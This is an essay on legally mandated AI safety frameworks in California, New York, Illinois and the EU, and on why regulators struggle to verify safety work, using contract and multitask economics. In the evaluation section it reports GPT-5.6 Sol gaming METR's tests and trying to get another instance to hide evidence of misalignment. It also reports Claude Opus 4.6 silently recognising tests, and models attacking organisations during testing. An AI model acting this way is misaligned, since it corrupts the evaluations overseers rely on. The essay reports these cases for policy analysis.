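# Mandating AI safety effort that regulators cannot verify

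## What a regulator can and cannot observe about AI safety work

AI safety mandates are legal duties on companies that build advanced AI to limit the risk that their systems cause serious harm. Many of these duties concern documents. Laws in some US states and in the European Union require large developers to write safety policies and follow them. An official can easily confirm that a company has filed such a document, but judging the work behind it is much harder. A company can therefore engage in paper compliance, which means meeting the documentary requirements without doing the work the documents are supposed to reflect. How easily it can do this under a given law depends on what outsiders can find out about safety work and how much of that they could prove.

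A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains the largest general-purpose AI models. US state laws set the threshold at models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Alignment work is the research and engineering a developer does to try to make an AI system pursue the aims the developer intends. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) recounts an early failure to show why this work is needed. OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finished the race.

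A safety evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, in order to estimate its risks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds, including High and the more serious Critical, in areas such as cybersecurity. A system card describes a model's tests and safeguards, and is written by the model's developer. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), issued when it released the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI treated them as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and as below High in AI self-improvement.

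### A ladder of five checks

A regulator with that system card on the desk could try to establish five things, in rising order of difficulty:

1. The document exists.
2. The firm followed it.
3. The test results it reports are accurate.
4. The tests measure the risk.
5. The model is safe.

One evaluation shows how quickly verification gets harder. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests frontier models, examined GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three, shortly before OpenAI published the card.

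A regulator can quickly confirm that both documents exist, since they are online. Whether OpenAI followed its framework is less clear. METR did not believe that Sol met the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, but this only partly supports OpenAI's classification, which placed Sol below the lower High threshold. METR based its opinion partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, so this outside check relied partly on OpenAI's own data.

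The evaluation had trouble with accuracy, which an auditor ought to be well placed to assess. METR's main measure is the "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. To calculate it, METR gave Sol over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. On one task it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests that would grade it, and on another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon therefore depended on how METR scored those attempts.

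| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

An auditor could check any one of these figures against the raw data and find it correct, but METR considered none of them a robust measurement. METR also noted that the wording of prompts and task instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so an equally honest evaluator with a different set-up might have produced different figures.

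The tests may not fully measure the risk. METR concentrated on capabilities and largely left alignment aside, because it thinks limited capability is the main thing preventing a catastrophic loss of control for now. Even a precise time horizon would therefore give only a partial answer to a regulator worried about what Sol is inclined to do. Another difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. METR observed Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. Anthropic met a related problem with its model Claude Opus 4.6, according to a passage of the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model scored better than the previous version on Anthropic's metric for stated awareness of being tested, but other analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so. The better score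 therefore didn't show that the tests had become sounder. This problem arises even before people are rewarded for better scores, at which point a measure tends to lose its value (Goodhart's law).

The evidence on the last question, whether the model is safe, can be ambiguous. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt. OpenAI had refrained from training against the model's chain of thought (its written-out reasoning), had monitored internal use and had told METR about the incidents it found, so METR inferred that OpenAI would probably notice worse tendencies too. These incidents included attempts by the model to get another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. But METR said it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer bad signs, because they might have learned to evade detection. A clean record could therefore come from a well-aligned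 model or from one that hides its faults, and METR judged that a traditional evaluation before release cannot distinguish the two without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Observable and verifiable

Economists have studied a general version of this problem for decades. In the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016), the background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, a "principal" (for example, a regulator) depends on an "agent" (for example, a firm) who chooses an action $a$, roughly a level of effort. The action costs the agent $c(a)$ and brings the principal a benefit $b(a) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is luck. If the principal could tie payments and penalties to $a$ itself, a large enough penalty for slacking would solve the problem. Often the principal cannot, because $a$ is a hidden action, which means that the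 principal cannot observe it. The resulting problem is called moral hazard.

An action is observable if the parties concerned can see it, and verifiable if a regulator or court can establish it well enough to base a penalty on it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield add that enforcers must be able to verify it at reasonable cost. In its work on Sol, METR could observe a good deal that a regulator reading its post could not use as evidence. Its staff saw raw chains of thought and learned of internal incidents, but under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published text. METR reports that the review was for confidentiality and did not lead it to change any conclusions. It also acknowledges that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation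 as robust formal oversight.

Private prisons offer an example close to paper compliance. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), by the economist Oliver Hart, describes the elaborate contracts that American governments write with private prison companies, covering food, hygiene, health care, education and more. Hart and his co-authors argued that these contracts leave large gaps on the use of force and the quality of the guards. A company can therefore comply with every clause and still save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards, and Hart cites some evidence that private prisons are more violent than public ones. The inmates and the warden presumably know what the guards are like, but the contract gives a court little to enforce.

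Theorists have proposed ways for contracts to use facts that the parties can observe but cannot prove to a court. In one scheme that Hart discusses, a coal mine's manager announces her costs, and the power plant that buys the coal may challenge the figure. A challenge triggers a fine and a test offer, at a price the manager would accept only if she had overstated her costs. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy, but Hart knows of no contract that uses the scheme. It would also suit AI safety poorly, because the challenger must already know the truth, and a regulator usually does not.

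Alignment work looks more like another case in the Academy's paper, in which a company hires a researcher to develop a new technology. It may be impossible to verify afterwards either the quality of the technology or its effect on profit, so the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences concludes that pay for performance may be of little use. The same paper describes the "informativeness principle", under which an incentive scheme should use an additional signal only if it carries further information about the agent's action. Under a safety mandate, if a careless developer can write a safety framework as easily as a careful developer can, a regulator learns almost nothing about effort from the framework's existence. Penalizing developers that don't have a framework will lead them to write one, but it won't necessarily make them more careful.

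### Why safety work is hard to verify, and what more staff could do

Three separate causes keep safety work unverifiable, and they call for different remedies.

The developer knows more than the regulator. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) describes a situation in which only a few self-interested private actors know about the risks and legislators rely on the industry's expertise. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) likewise found "systemic opacity in key areas" and recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The gap is wide even for specialists. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of AI systems automating research and development, and found that Anthropic's argument relied substantially on non-public evidence,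 such as internal test suites and monitoring. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and supplied a draft of its own internal review, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines that the review anticipated. Competent people with access and time to ask questions can evidently narrow the gap.

There is also no agreed measure of alignment. Bommasani and colleagues point to a "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation", and Stanford HAI cautions that turning a phrase like "dangerous capabilities" into something measurable is not self-evident, involves value judgments, and may in some cases be technically infeasible. Developers lack such a measure too, so even if OpenAI handed over every file it has, the regulator would still have no number to compare with a legal limit.

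Finally, the harms that would expose poor work are rare or slow to appear. This makes them a poor basis for the usual remedy for hidden action, which is to reward or punish results, as company boards do when they tie a chief executive's pay to the share price. Suppose a careful developer runs a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year and a careless one runs a 1% risk. The careful developer has about a 99% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, and the careless one has about a 90% chance. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore barely distinguish them, although the careless developer is ten times as dangerous.

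More staff could fix only the first of these, and only if the law also gave them access to what the developer holds. More staff are needed. In a statement that Häggström reproduces in *The situation we are in*, someone at METR calls the organisation and others like it "woefully under-resourced". Some of the tasks that person lists depend on headcount, such as reading and answering developers' safety claims. Another is developing the science needed to assess the risks, and hiring helps with that slowly and without any guarantee. METR's experience with Sol suggests that hiring has limits, since skilled evaluators with unusual access still ended up with three incompatible numbers. Hiring more inspectors also won't make rare harms frequent enough to use as a measure.

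### Crash tests, drug trials and AI tests

Regulators verify safety in other industries by testing products before sale. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue that AI tests will not mature into something similar without a major technical breakthrough. On their account, a test is useful to a regulator only if a causal theory connects the cases tested with future cases. US rules require crash tests mainly at 35 miles per hour. Newton's second law, $F = m \times a$, lets a regulator infer from one crash that the car will also withstand slower ones, because a gentler deceleration means a smaller force. Drug trials rest on theory in a similar way. If biology implies that the right dose scales with body weight, investigators know to recruit patients of different weights and can apply the results to future patients of similar weight.

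Deep learning, the technique behind all current frontier models, has no such theory. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights to capture useful statistical patterns, and nobody can tell from the weights which patterns a model uses. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing a talking toy on a list of safe and dangerous requests. Every dangerous request on the list happens to contain the word "help", and no safe one does. A toy that had only learned to refuse sentences containing "help" would get a perfect score but still answer a child who typed "provide instructions for building a bomb". Real models have made similar mistakes; one tended to answer yes to any question containing the words "Do you see a". Stanovsky and colleagues argue that full disclosure of the training data and network design would not solve this, because the developer cannot interpret the weights either.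 They conclude that it is currently impossible to know whether a benchmark of any size indicates future behaviour, and they would require human oversight wherever the stakes are high.

That conclusion is probably too strong, as their own example of drugs shows. They concede that approved drugs have side effects for unknown reasons, and reply that regulation needs only the best causal theory available at the time. But much of what we learn from a drug trial comes from sampling. If the patients in a trial resemble those who will later take the drug, the results carry over to a useful degree even if nobody understands the mechanism. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot. An evaluator who draws 3,000 requests at random from real traffic and finds no dangerous answer can be about 95% confident that the failure rate on such traffic is below one in a thousand, without any theory of how the network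 works. A larger sample would tighten the bound.

The remaining argument is narrower but still serious for anyone regulating catastrophic risk. The sampling guarantee covers only the kind of traffic the evaluator sampled, while the worst outcomes are likely to come from requests too rare to appear in the sample, hostile users searching for a weakness, or uses that do not exist yet. The guarantee also assumes that the model treats a test like any other request. That assumption is safe for a car in a crash test, but Anthropic's own analysis suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 could often tell when it was being tested.

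## Laws that require developers to publish and follow their own safety framework

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers of frontier AI to write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. A developer that breaks its own rules can be fined, but none of these laws sets a test that a model must pass before release. They mostly cover the more basic checks: whether a framework exists, whether the developer followed it and, to some extent, whether it described its results honestly. The developer decides how much safety to promise. The European Union also relies on frameworks, but it adds a duty to reduce the risks and gives officials stronger powers to ask questions.

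### What California requires

California's law, SB 53, dates from September 2025 and puts its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers". These are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive's copy of the Act, such a developer must write a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects. They include:

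- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- the mitigations it then applies
- its use of third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations
- the security of its unreleased model weights
- the risks from models it uses internally.

The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The Act lets developers set the thresholds and choose the mitigations, and it does not specify when they must hold a model back.

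The developer must publish the framework on its website and review it at least once a year. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card. The report summarizes the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can apparently comply by saying so. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material if they explain the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

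Every three months, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It may choose another reasonable schedule if it informs the office in writing.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. A large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a compliant document, report a critical safety incident, or follow its own framework. It is also liable for a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, including the ban on misleading statements, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

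*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is legally unclear what would count as breaking a framework. The Act also has no rule for counting violations, so if a developer skips a promised test on three models, an Attorney General might count one violation or three.

### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators have already cut its maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. The amended act is close to SB 53 and often matches it word for word.

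A few differences matter for paper compliance. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each of the ten subjects, which gives an Attorney General a better argument against a framework made of generalities. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the confidential summaries and must agree to any schedule other than quarterly. The office can also write regulations and consider additional reporting requirements, so New York can ask for more without passing another law.

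New York also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement. The Act requires the statement to include names, addresses, major owners and contact people. The office can require other information, but it has no express power to refuse a filing because the developer's safety work is poor.

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, follows the same pattern on a slower timetable. It requires a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027 and a framework from 1 January 2028, and its maximum penalties match New York's. It also requires an annual independent audit, which an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required from 2030, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Developers must publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format to make claims about models easier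 to verify. This should help outsiders compare results across models, although it does not show whether a result is right.

### The EU's additional duty to reduce risk

The EU AI Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models and places extra duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can also be decisive. All providers must prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and summarize their training data. Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* explains that developers of systemic-risk models must also assess and reduce threats such as biological attacks, cyber offences, harmful manipulation and AI operating outside meaningful human control.

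A developer can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice, a voluntary companion to the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. According to Stelling and colleagues, signatories must give the Commission's AI Office a framework that meets specified risk-management criteria. The Commission gives developers reasons to sign. According to Skadden (2025), the Commission says in its guidance that signatories will benefit from "increased trust", that others should expect more requests for information and access, and that adherence is a relevant factor in setting fines.

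Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
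|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Framework duty** | In force | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | For signatories of the Code; Commission can enforce the Act since 2 August 2026 |
| **Who must have a framework** | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Signatories with systemic-risk models |
| **Who receives it** | The public | The public | The public | AI Office |
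| **Who receives confidential risk summaries** | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency | AI Office can demand documents |
| **Main violations** | Missing document, misleading statement, unreported incident, broken framework | Same | Same, plus missing audit | Breach of duties under the Act, including the duty to reduce systemic risk |
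| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Because of the duty to reduce risk, a developer could keep every promise in a weak framework and still break EU law. A news-agency report, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, gives deficient safety precautions as an example of a breach that can lead to a fine of this size. The Commission would have to prove that the precautions were deficient, which is much harder than proving that a firm skipped a test it had promised. It would face the same trouble with evidence that METR had with GPT-5.6 Sol.

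### Why a firm gains by promising little

The state laws resemble an employment contract in which the employee writes the performance target. Suppose that a developer promises a level of care $s$ and delivers a level $e$. It breaks its framework if

$$e < s$$

The threat of a fine gives the developer a reason to keep its safety effort $e$ from falling below the standard $s$ in its framework. It can raise $e$, which costs money and may delay a release, or lower $s$, which only requires editing the framework. In most safety regulation the state sets $s$, so the developer can only raise $e$.

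A larger fine doesn't solve this. If California multiplied its maximum fine by a hundred and changed nothing else, developers would have more reason to keep their promises, but also more reason to remove any promise they weren't sure of keeping. Removing a promise would probably be faster than doing the engineering work needed to keep it.

Vague wording lowers $s$ without making the reduction obvious. Firm A might write that an outside laboratory will test every new model for two weeks before release, while Firm B writes that it will seek outside testing "as appropriate". If both then release a model that no outsider has tested, an Attorney General could prove from contracts and dates that Firm A broke its framework, but Firm B can reply that it judged outside testing inappropriate for this model. The two firms took equal care, but only the one that made the clearer promise is exposed to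 enforcement. The ban on misleading statements doesn't help much against Firm B either, because it is hard to show that a promise to do what is appropriate was false.

We shouldn't expect $s$ to fall to zero, because developers face other pressures. Customers, investors and prospective employees may prefer a developer with a serious framework. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. A framework of pure generalities might also fail to count as a "compliant document", especially in New York. But none of these pressures depends on the fine for breaking a framework, and that fine on its own encourages developers to draft cautiously.

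### What developers have promised so far

The best evidence on what frameworks contain comes from the same study, which Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI published in December 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to score the frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

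Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. This suggests that at least some of the missing commitments are practical, since competitors have already made many of them. The composite company would still miss nearly half of the available score because some commitments are weak or absent at all twelve.

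The low scores have more than one cause, which the breakdown by subject helps to separate. In risk governance, such as who makes decisions and who audits them, the median was 20% and the best-practice score was 75%. Companies know how to do this, because banks and airlines have done it for decades. Yet the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. In risk analysis and evaluation, the median was 17%, but even the best practices added up to only 39%. Here companies are probably also limited by the science, as METR was when it tried to measure Sol. A state could fairly demand better governance now, but demanding better measurement would partly mean demanding research results.

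Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used the kind of wording that helps Firm B, such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", for important actions, including pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Companies also tended to commit to developing mitigations later instead of naming them in advance. An official would struggle to show that a company had breached such a document.

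But this study can't show that legal penalties made the frameworks vague. The companies had published them as voluntary policies before any of the three states could fine a developer for breaking one. Technical uncertainty also gives honest developers a reason to keep their commitments flexible. The study does show that developers already had plenty of flexible language they could reuse when the laws took effect.

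The researchers state that their scores assess the presence of commitments rather than their quality, that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice, and that scoring involves subjective judgement. A company could therefore score well by promising an elaborate but useless procedure, and would score badly if it did excellent work without describing it. The benchmark is also partly the researchers' own, since it follows a risk-management framework by Campos and others, and Siméon Campos is one of the study's researchers. A different benchmark might change the percentages considerably, though the quotations behind them are harder to dispute.

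### Changing the promise

A developer that has promised too much can also revise its framework. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments or made them less specific without clear justification. They add that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a retreat.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework that had scored highest in the study. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if adequate safeguards were not in place. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Two months earlier, Stelling and colleagues had warned about conditions like this, which depend on the behaviour of rivals,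 because if several companies measure their risk against one another, all of their standards can slip together.

One reasonable argument for the change is that the world may be no safer if one careful company stops and less careful ones carry on. Semafor described the motive as competition, not fear of a fine, so the episode is weak evidence that laws like SB 53 cause developers to retreat from their safety commitments. Anthropic had also adopted the policy voluntarily, and it isn't certain that California could ever have enforced the pledge.

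SB 53 would allow the same change even to a framework that the state can enforce. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which partly answers the complaint about unexplained revisions. But no official has to approve the change, and the Act sets no standard for the justification, so a developer that expects to miss a commitment can amend it first. The Act also leaves unclear which version binds the developer between changing the framework and publishing the change.

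Legislators could make it harder for developers to withdraw promises, for example by requiring six months' notice, but developers would then promise less at the start. They would also have to keep following procedures that had turned out to be useless, and tests in this field can go out of date within a year. A firm that writes its own rules will probably make specific commitments only if it can revise them freely.

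### How large the penalties are

In May 2026 Anthropic put its annualized revenue at more than $47 billion, or about $89,000 a minute. At that rate, California's maximum penalty of $1 million equals about 11 minutes of revenue, and the $3 million that New York and Illinois can seek for a repeat violation about 34 minutes.

These sums look small beside the value of a faster release. At the same rate, Anthropic takes in about $129 million a day. A developer of that size could break a promise in order to launch a day earlier, pay the full $1 million, and still come out ahead if the early launch raised that day's revenue by 1%. This calculation assumes that the state finds out about the broken promise, and it omits bad publicity and lawsuits under other laws, which SB 53 expressly leaves available.

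The EU's maximum fine is much higher. For a company with annual turnover of $47 billion, 3% is about $1.4 billion, or 11 days of revenue. The percentage exceeds the €15 million alternative once turnover passes €500 million, so it sets the maximum for nearly any company that the American states would class as large.

When developers write their own safety standards, a low maximum penalty has the advantage of giving them little financial reason to remove specific promises from their frameworks. However, it gives them equally little financial reason to keep those promises. For a developer like Anthropic, the maximum penalty per violation equals only 11 minutes of revenue.

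### The case for starting with disclosure

Supporters of these laws argue that governments know too little to write good rules and need a way to learn. They don't claim that a published framework proves a model safe. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies disclose how they manage risk, while public bodies check what the companies claim. In *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), John Bailey likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

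Stelling and colleagues could identify the gaps in twelve safety frameworks, and show that competitors had filled many of them, only because the companies had published the documents. A law that requires publication makes the same analysis possible for companies that would prefer not to publish. It can also attach penalties to false claims. An exaggerated safety claim in a voluntary policy may be mere advertising, but under SB 53 a materially false one can lead to a penalty. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith protects honest mistakes. It will also protect many optimistic claims, because the evidence on safety leaves wide room for interpretation.

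The rules can also change. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the Act's main definitions, and New York's office can add requirements by regulation. A regulator could require every developer to adopt practices that leading companies already follow. But developers can foresee this, and knowing that a voluntary promise may become a legal minimum gives them another reason to promise less. Economists call this the ratchet effect, after the factory managers who held back output so that planners wouldn't raise their targets.

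Verification is the weaker half of "trust but verify" under SB 53. The law requires developers to keep unredacted documents for five years, but it gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to demand them, question staff or test a model. The Attorney General could obtain evidence in a lawsuit, but would first need grounds to bring one. Ziosi and co-authors accept that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models, and they treat the level of detail in frameworks as a choice the state has yet to get right. Two of the report's writers have since joined organisations with a direct stake in that choice: one went to Anthropic and another to the Office of Emergency Services. The report's case is persuasive as a defence of a first step, but it depends heavily on California taking the later steps.

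### Enforcement to date

Of the four regimes, the EU's has the clearest record of officials using their powers. On 29 August 2026, four weeks after those powers began, the AI Office issued its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes them as legally binding. Each request must state its purpose and a deadline, and the Commission can fine a company that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) notes that these requests come before any formal proceedings. They therefore do not imply that a recipient broke the law.

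In New York, enforcement cannot begin until the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The new office in the Department of Financial Services will then act as the state's specialist unit, and large developers will pay its costs. The office can fine a developer $1,000 a day, but only for failing to file a disclosure statement or to correct false information in one. The Attorney General must sue to penalize a developer for breaking its framework or misleading the public.

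The European requests show that breaches are easiest to pursue when they are publicly visible or when officials already have evidence of a failure. According to Mondaq, one set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office. Anyone could have compiled most of that list from public web pages. The other set concerned model security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not at first name the recipients, but cash.ch later identified OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had admitted that their models attacked other organisations during tests, so officials had evidence of a failure before they asked about the safeguards.

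## Why rewarding measured safety tasks can reduce unmeasured ones

A law can penalize a developer for skipping an evaluation it promised, but not for doing poor alignment research, which officials can't verify. A mandate therefore raises the value of evaluations to the developer but not the value of research, so the developer may move people from research to evaluations. Its models could then end up less safe even if every evaluation is honest. Economists call this the multitask problem.

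### Teachers and test scores

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, introduced the theory with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers paid by scores to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills, which the tests did not cover. Older economic models could not represent this objection because they gave the worker only one task. A worker with two tasks can respond to a bonus for one by working harder or by taking time from the other.

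In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills and higher-order thinking. A test measures the teaching of basic skills with some random error, and nothing measures the teaching of higher-order thinking. The school pays a fixed wage plus a bonus $\alpha$ for each unit of measured performance. The best bonus is

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

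Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values to the school of a little more effort on basic skills and on higher-order thinking. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ measure how quickly each task gets harder for the teacher as she does more of it, and $C_{12}$ measures how much harder extra effort on one task makes further effort on the other. The teacher's aversion to risk is $r$, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the error in the test.

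The sign of $C_{12}$ matters most. If it is positive, the tasks are substitutes, as when a teacher who spends the morning on arithmetic drills has less energy for a discussion in the afternoon. The best bonus is then smaller, because the school must subtract the value of the lost discussion from the value of the extra arithmetic. If $C_{12}$ is negative, the tasks are complements, so effort on one makes the other easier and the school should pay a larger bonus.

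A more accurate test does not solve the problem, because it reduces $\sigma^2$, which appears only in the denominator. If the lost discussion is worth more than the extra arithmetic, the numerator is negative, and the school should pay no bonus even if the test is perfect. The same would be true of a regulator whose evaluations measured dangerous capabilities without error.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe an extreme case, in which a homeowner hires a builder. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but cannot measure attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some attention to detail. The builder can switch attention freely between speed and care. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, then draws all of the builder's attention to speed, so the homeowner does best to pay a fixed price. This result depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that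 the builder will do some careful work without extra pay, because people take some pleasure in work up to a limit.

Researchers have also applied these ideas to AI systems themselves. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compared designing a system's rewards with writing a contract. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, use Holmstrom and Milgrom's framework to argue that an AI agent will put too little effort into any aspect of quality that its evaluation misses. In that work the developer sets the incentives and the model responds to them, so the proof does not establish whether a regulator's incentives lead a developer to neglect research.

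### An illustration with two safety tasks

A simplified version of the theory, with invented numbers, shows how a safety mandate could backfire. A developer chooses an amount $e_1$ of documented evaluations and an amount $e_2$ of alignment research that no outsider can measure. Its costs are

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(e_1^2 + e_2^2) + \gamma e_1 e_2$$

The number $\gamma$ lies between −1 and 1 and does the job of $C_{12}$. It is positive if evaluations and research compete and negative if they help each other. Evaluations bring the firm a private gain of $b_1$ per unit, perhaps because customers ask for them, and research brings it $b_2$ per unit. The regulator adds a reward $\beta$ for each unit of evaluations, which could be a penalty avoided. The firm increases each activity until one more unit costs as much as it brings in:

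$$b_1 + \beta = e_1 + \gamma e_2 \qquad\qquad b_2 = e_2 + \gamma e_1$$

Solving the two equations gives

$$e_1 = \frac{b_1 + \beta - \gamma b_2}{1 - \gamma^2} \qquad\qquad e_2 = \frac{b_2 - \gamma(b_1 + \beta)}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

as long as neither amount is negative. If $\gamma$ is positive, a higher $\beta$ reduces research, and each extra unit of evaluations displaces $\gamma$ units of it.

Suppose $b_1 = 2$ and $b_2 = 3$, and each unit of evaluations is worth 2 to society and each unit of research 6. The firm then captures the full value of its evaluations but only half the value of its research.

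| | Reward β | Evaluations | Research | Gross social benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks compete (γ = 0.5)** | 0 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 17.3 |
| | 2 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 14.7 |
| **Tasks unrelated (γ = 0)** | 0 | 2 | 3 | 22 |
| | 2 | 4 | 3 | 26 |
| **Tasks help each other (γ = −0.5)** | 0 | 4.67 | 5.33 | 41.3 |
| | 2 | 7.33 | 6.67 | 54.7 |

If the tasks compete, the regulator sees five times as many evaluations as before and has good reason to think the policy is working. But research halves, the gross benefit to society falls from 17.3 to 14.7, and the firm's costs rise from 4.7 to 8.7. If the tasks complement each other, the same reward increases both evaluations and research.

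A mandate can do good even when it displaces research. With these social values, the reward raises the gross benefit whenever $\gamma$ is less than one third, because the extra evaluations are then worth more than the lost research. Critics of a mandate would need to show that it displaces a lot of research, or that the research is far more valuable than the evaluations.

Real mandates usually set a minimum instead of paying for each evaluation. If a law requires at least $m$ units of evaluations and the firm would otherwise do less, the firm chooses research effort $e_2 = b_2 - \gamma m$. A minimum of 3.33 would cut research by the same amount as the reward did. A minimum below 0.67 would change nothing, since the firm already does that much. Under the American state laws, developers write their own frameworks, so many will probably promise roughly what they already do. Those promises would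 displace little research but also add few evaluations.

### Do evaluations and research compete at AI companies?

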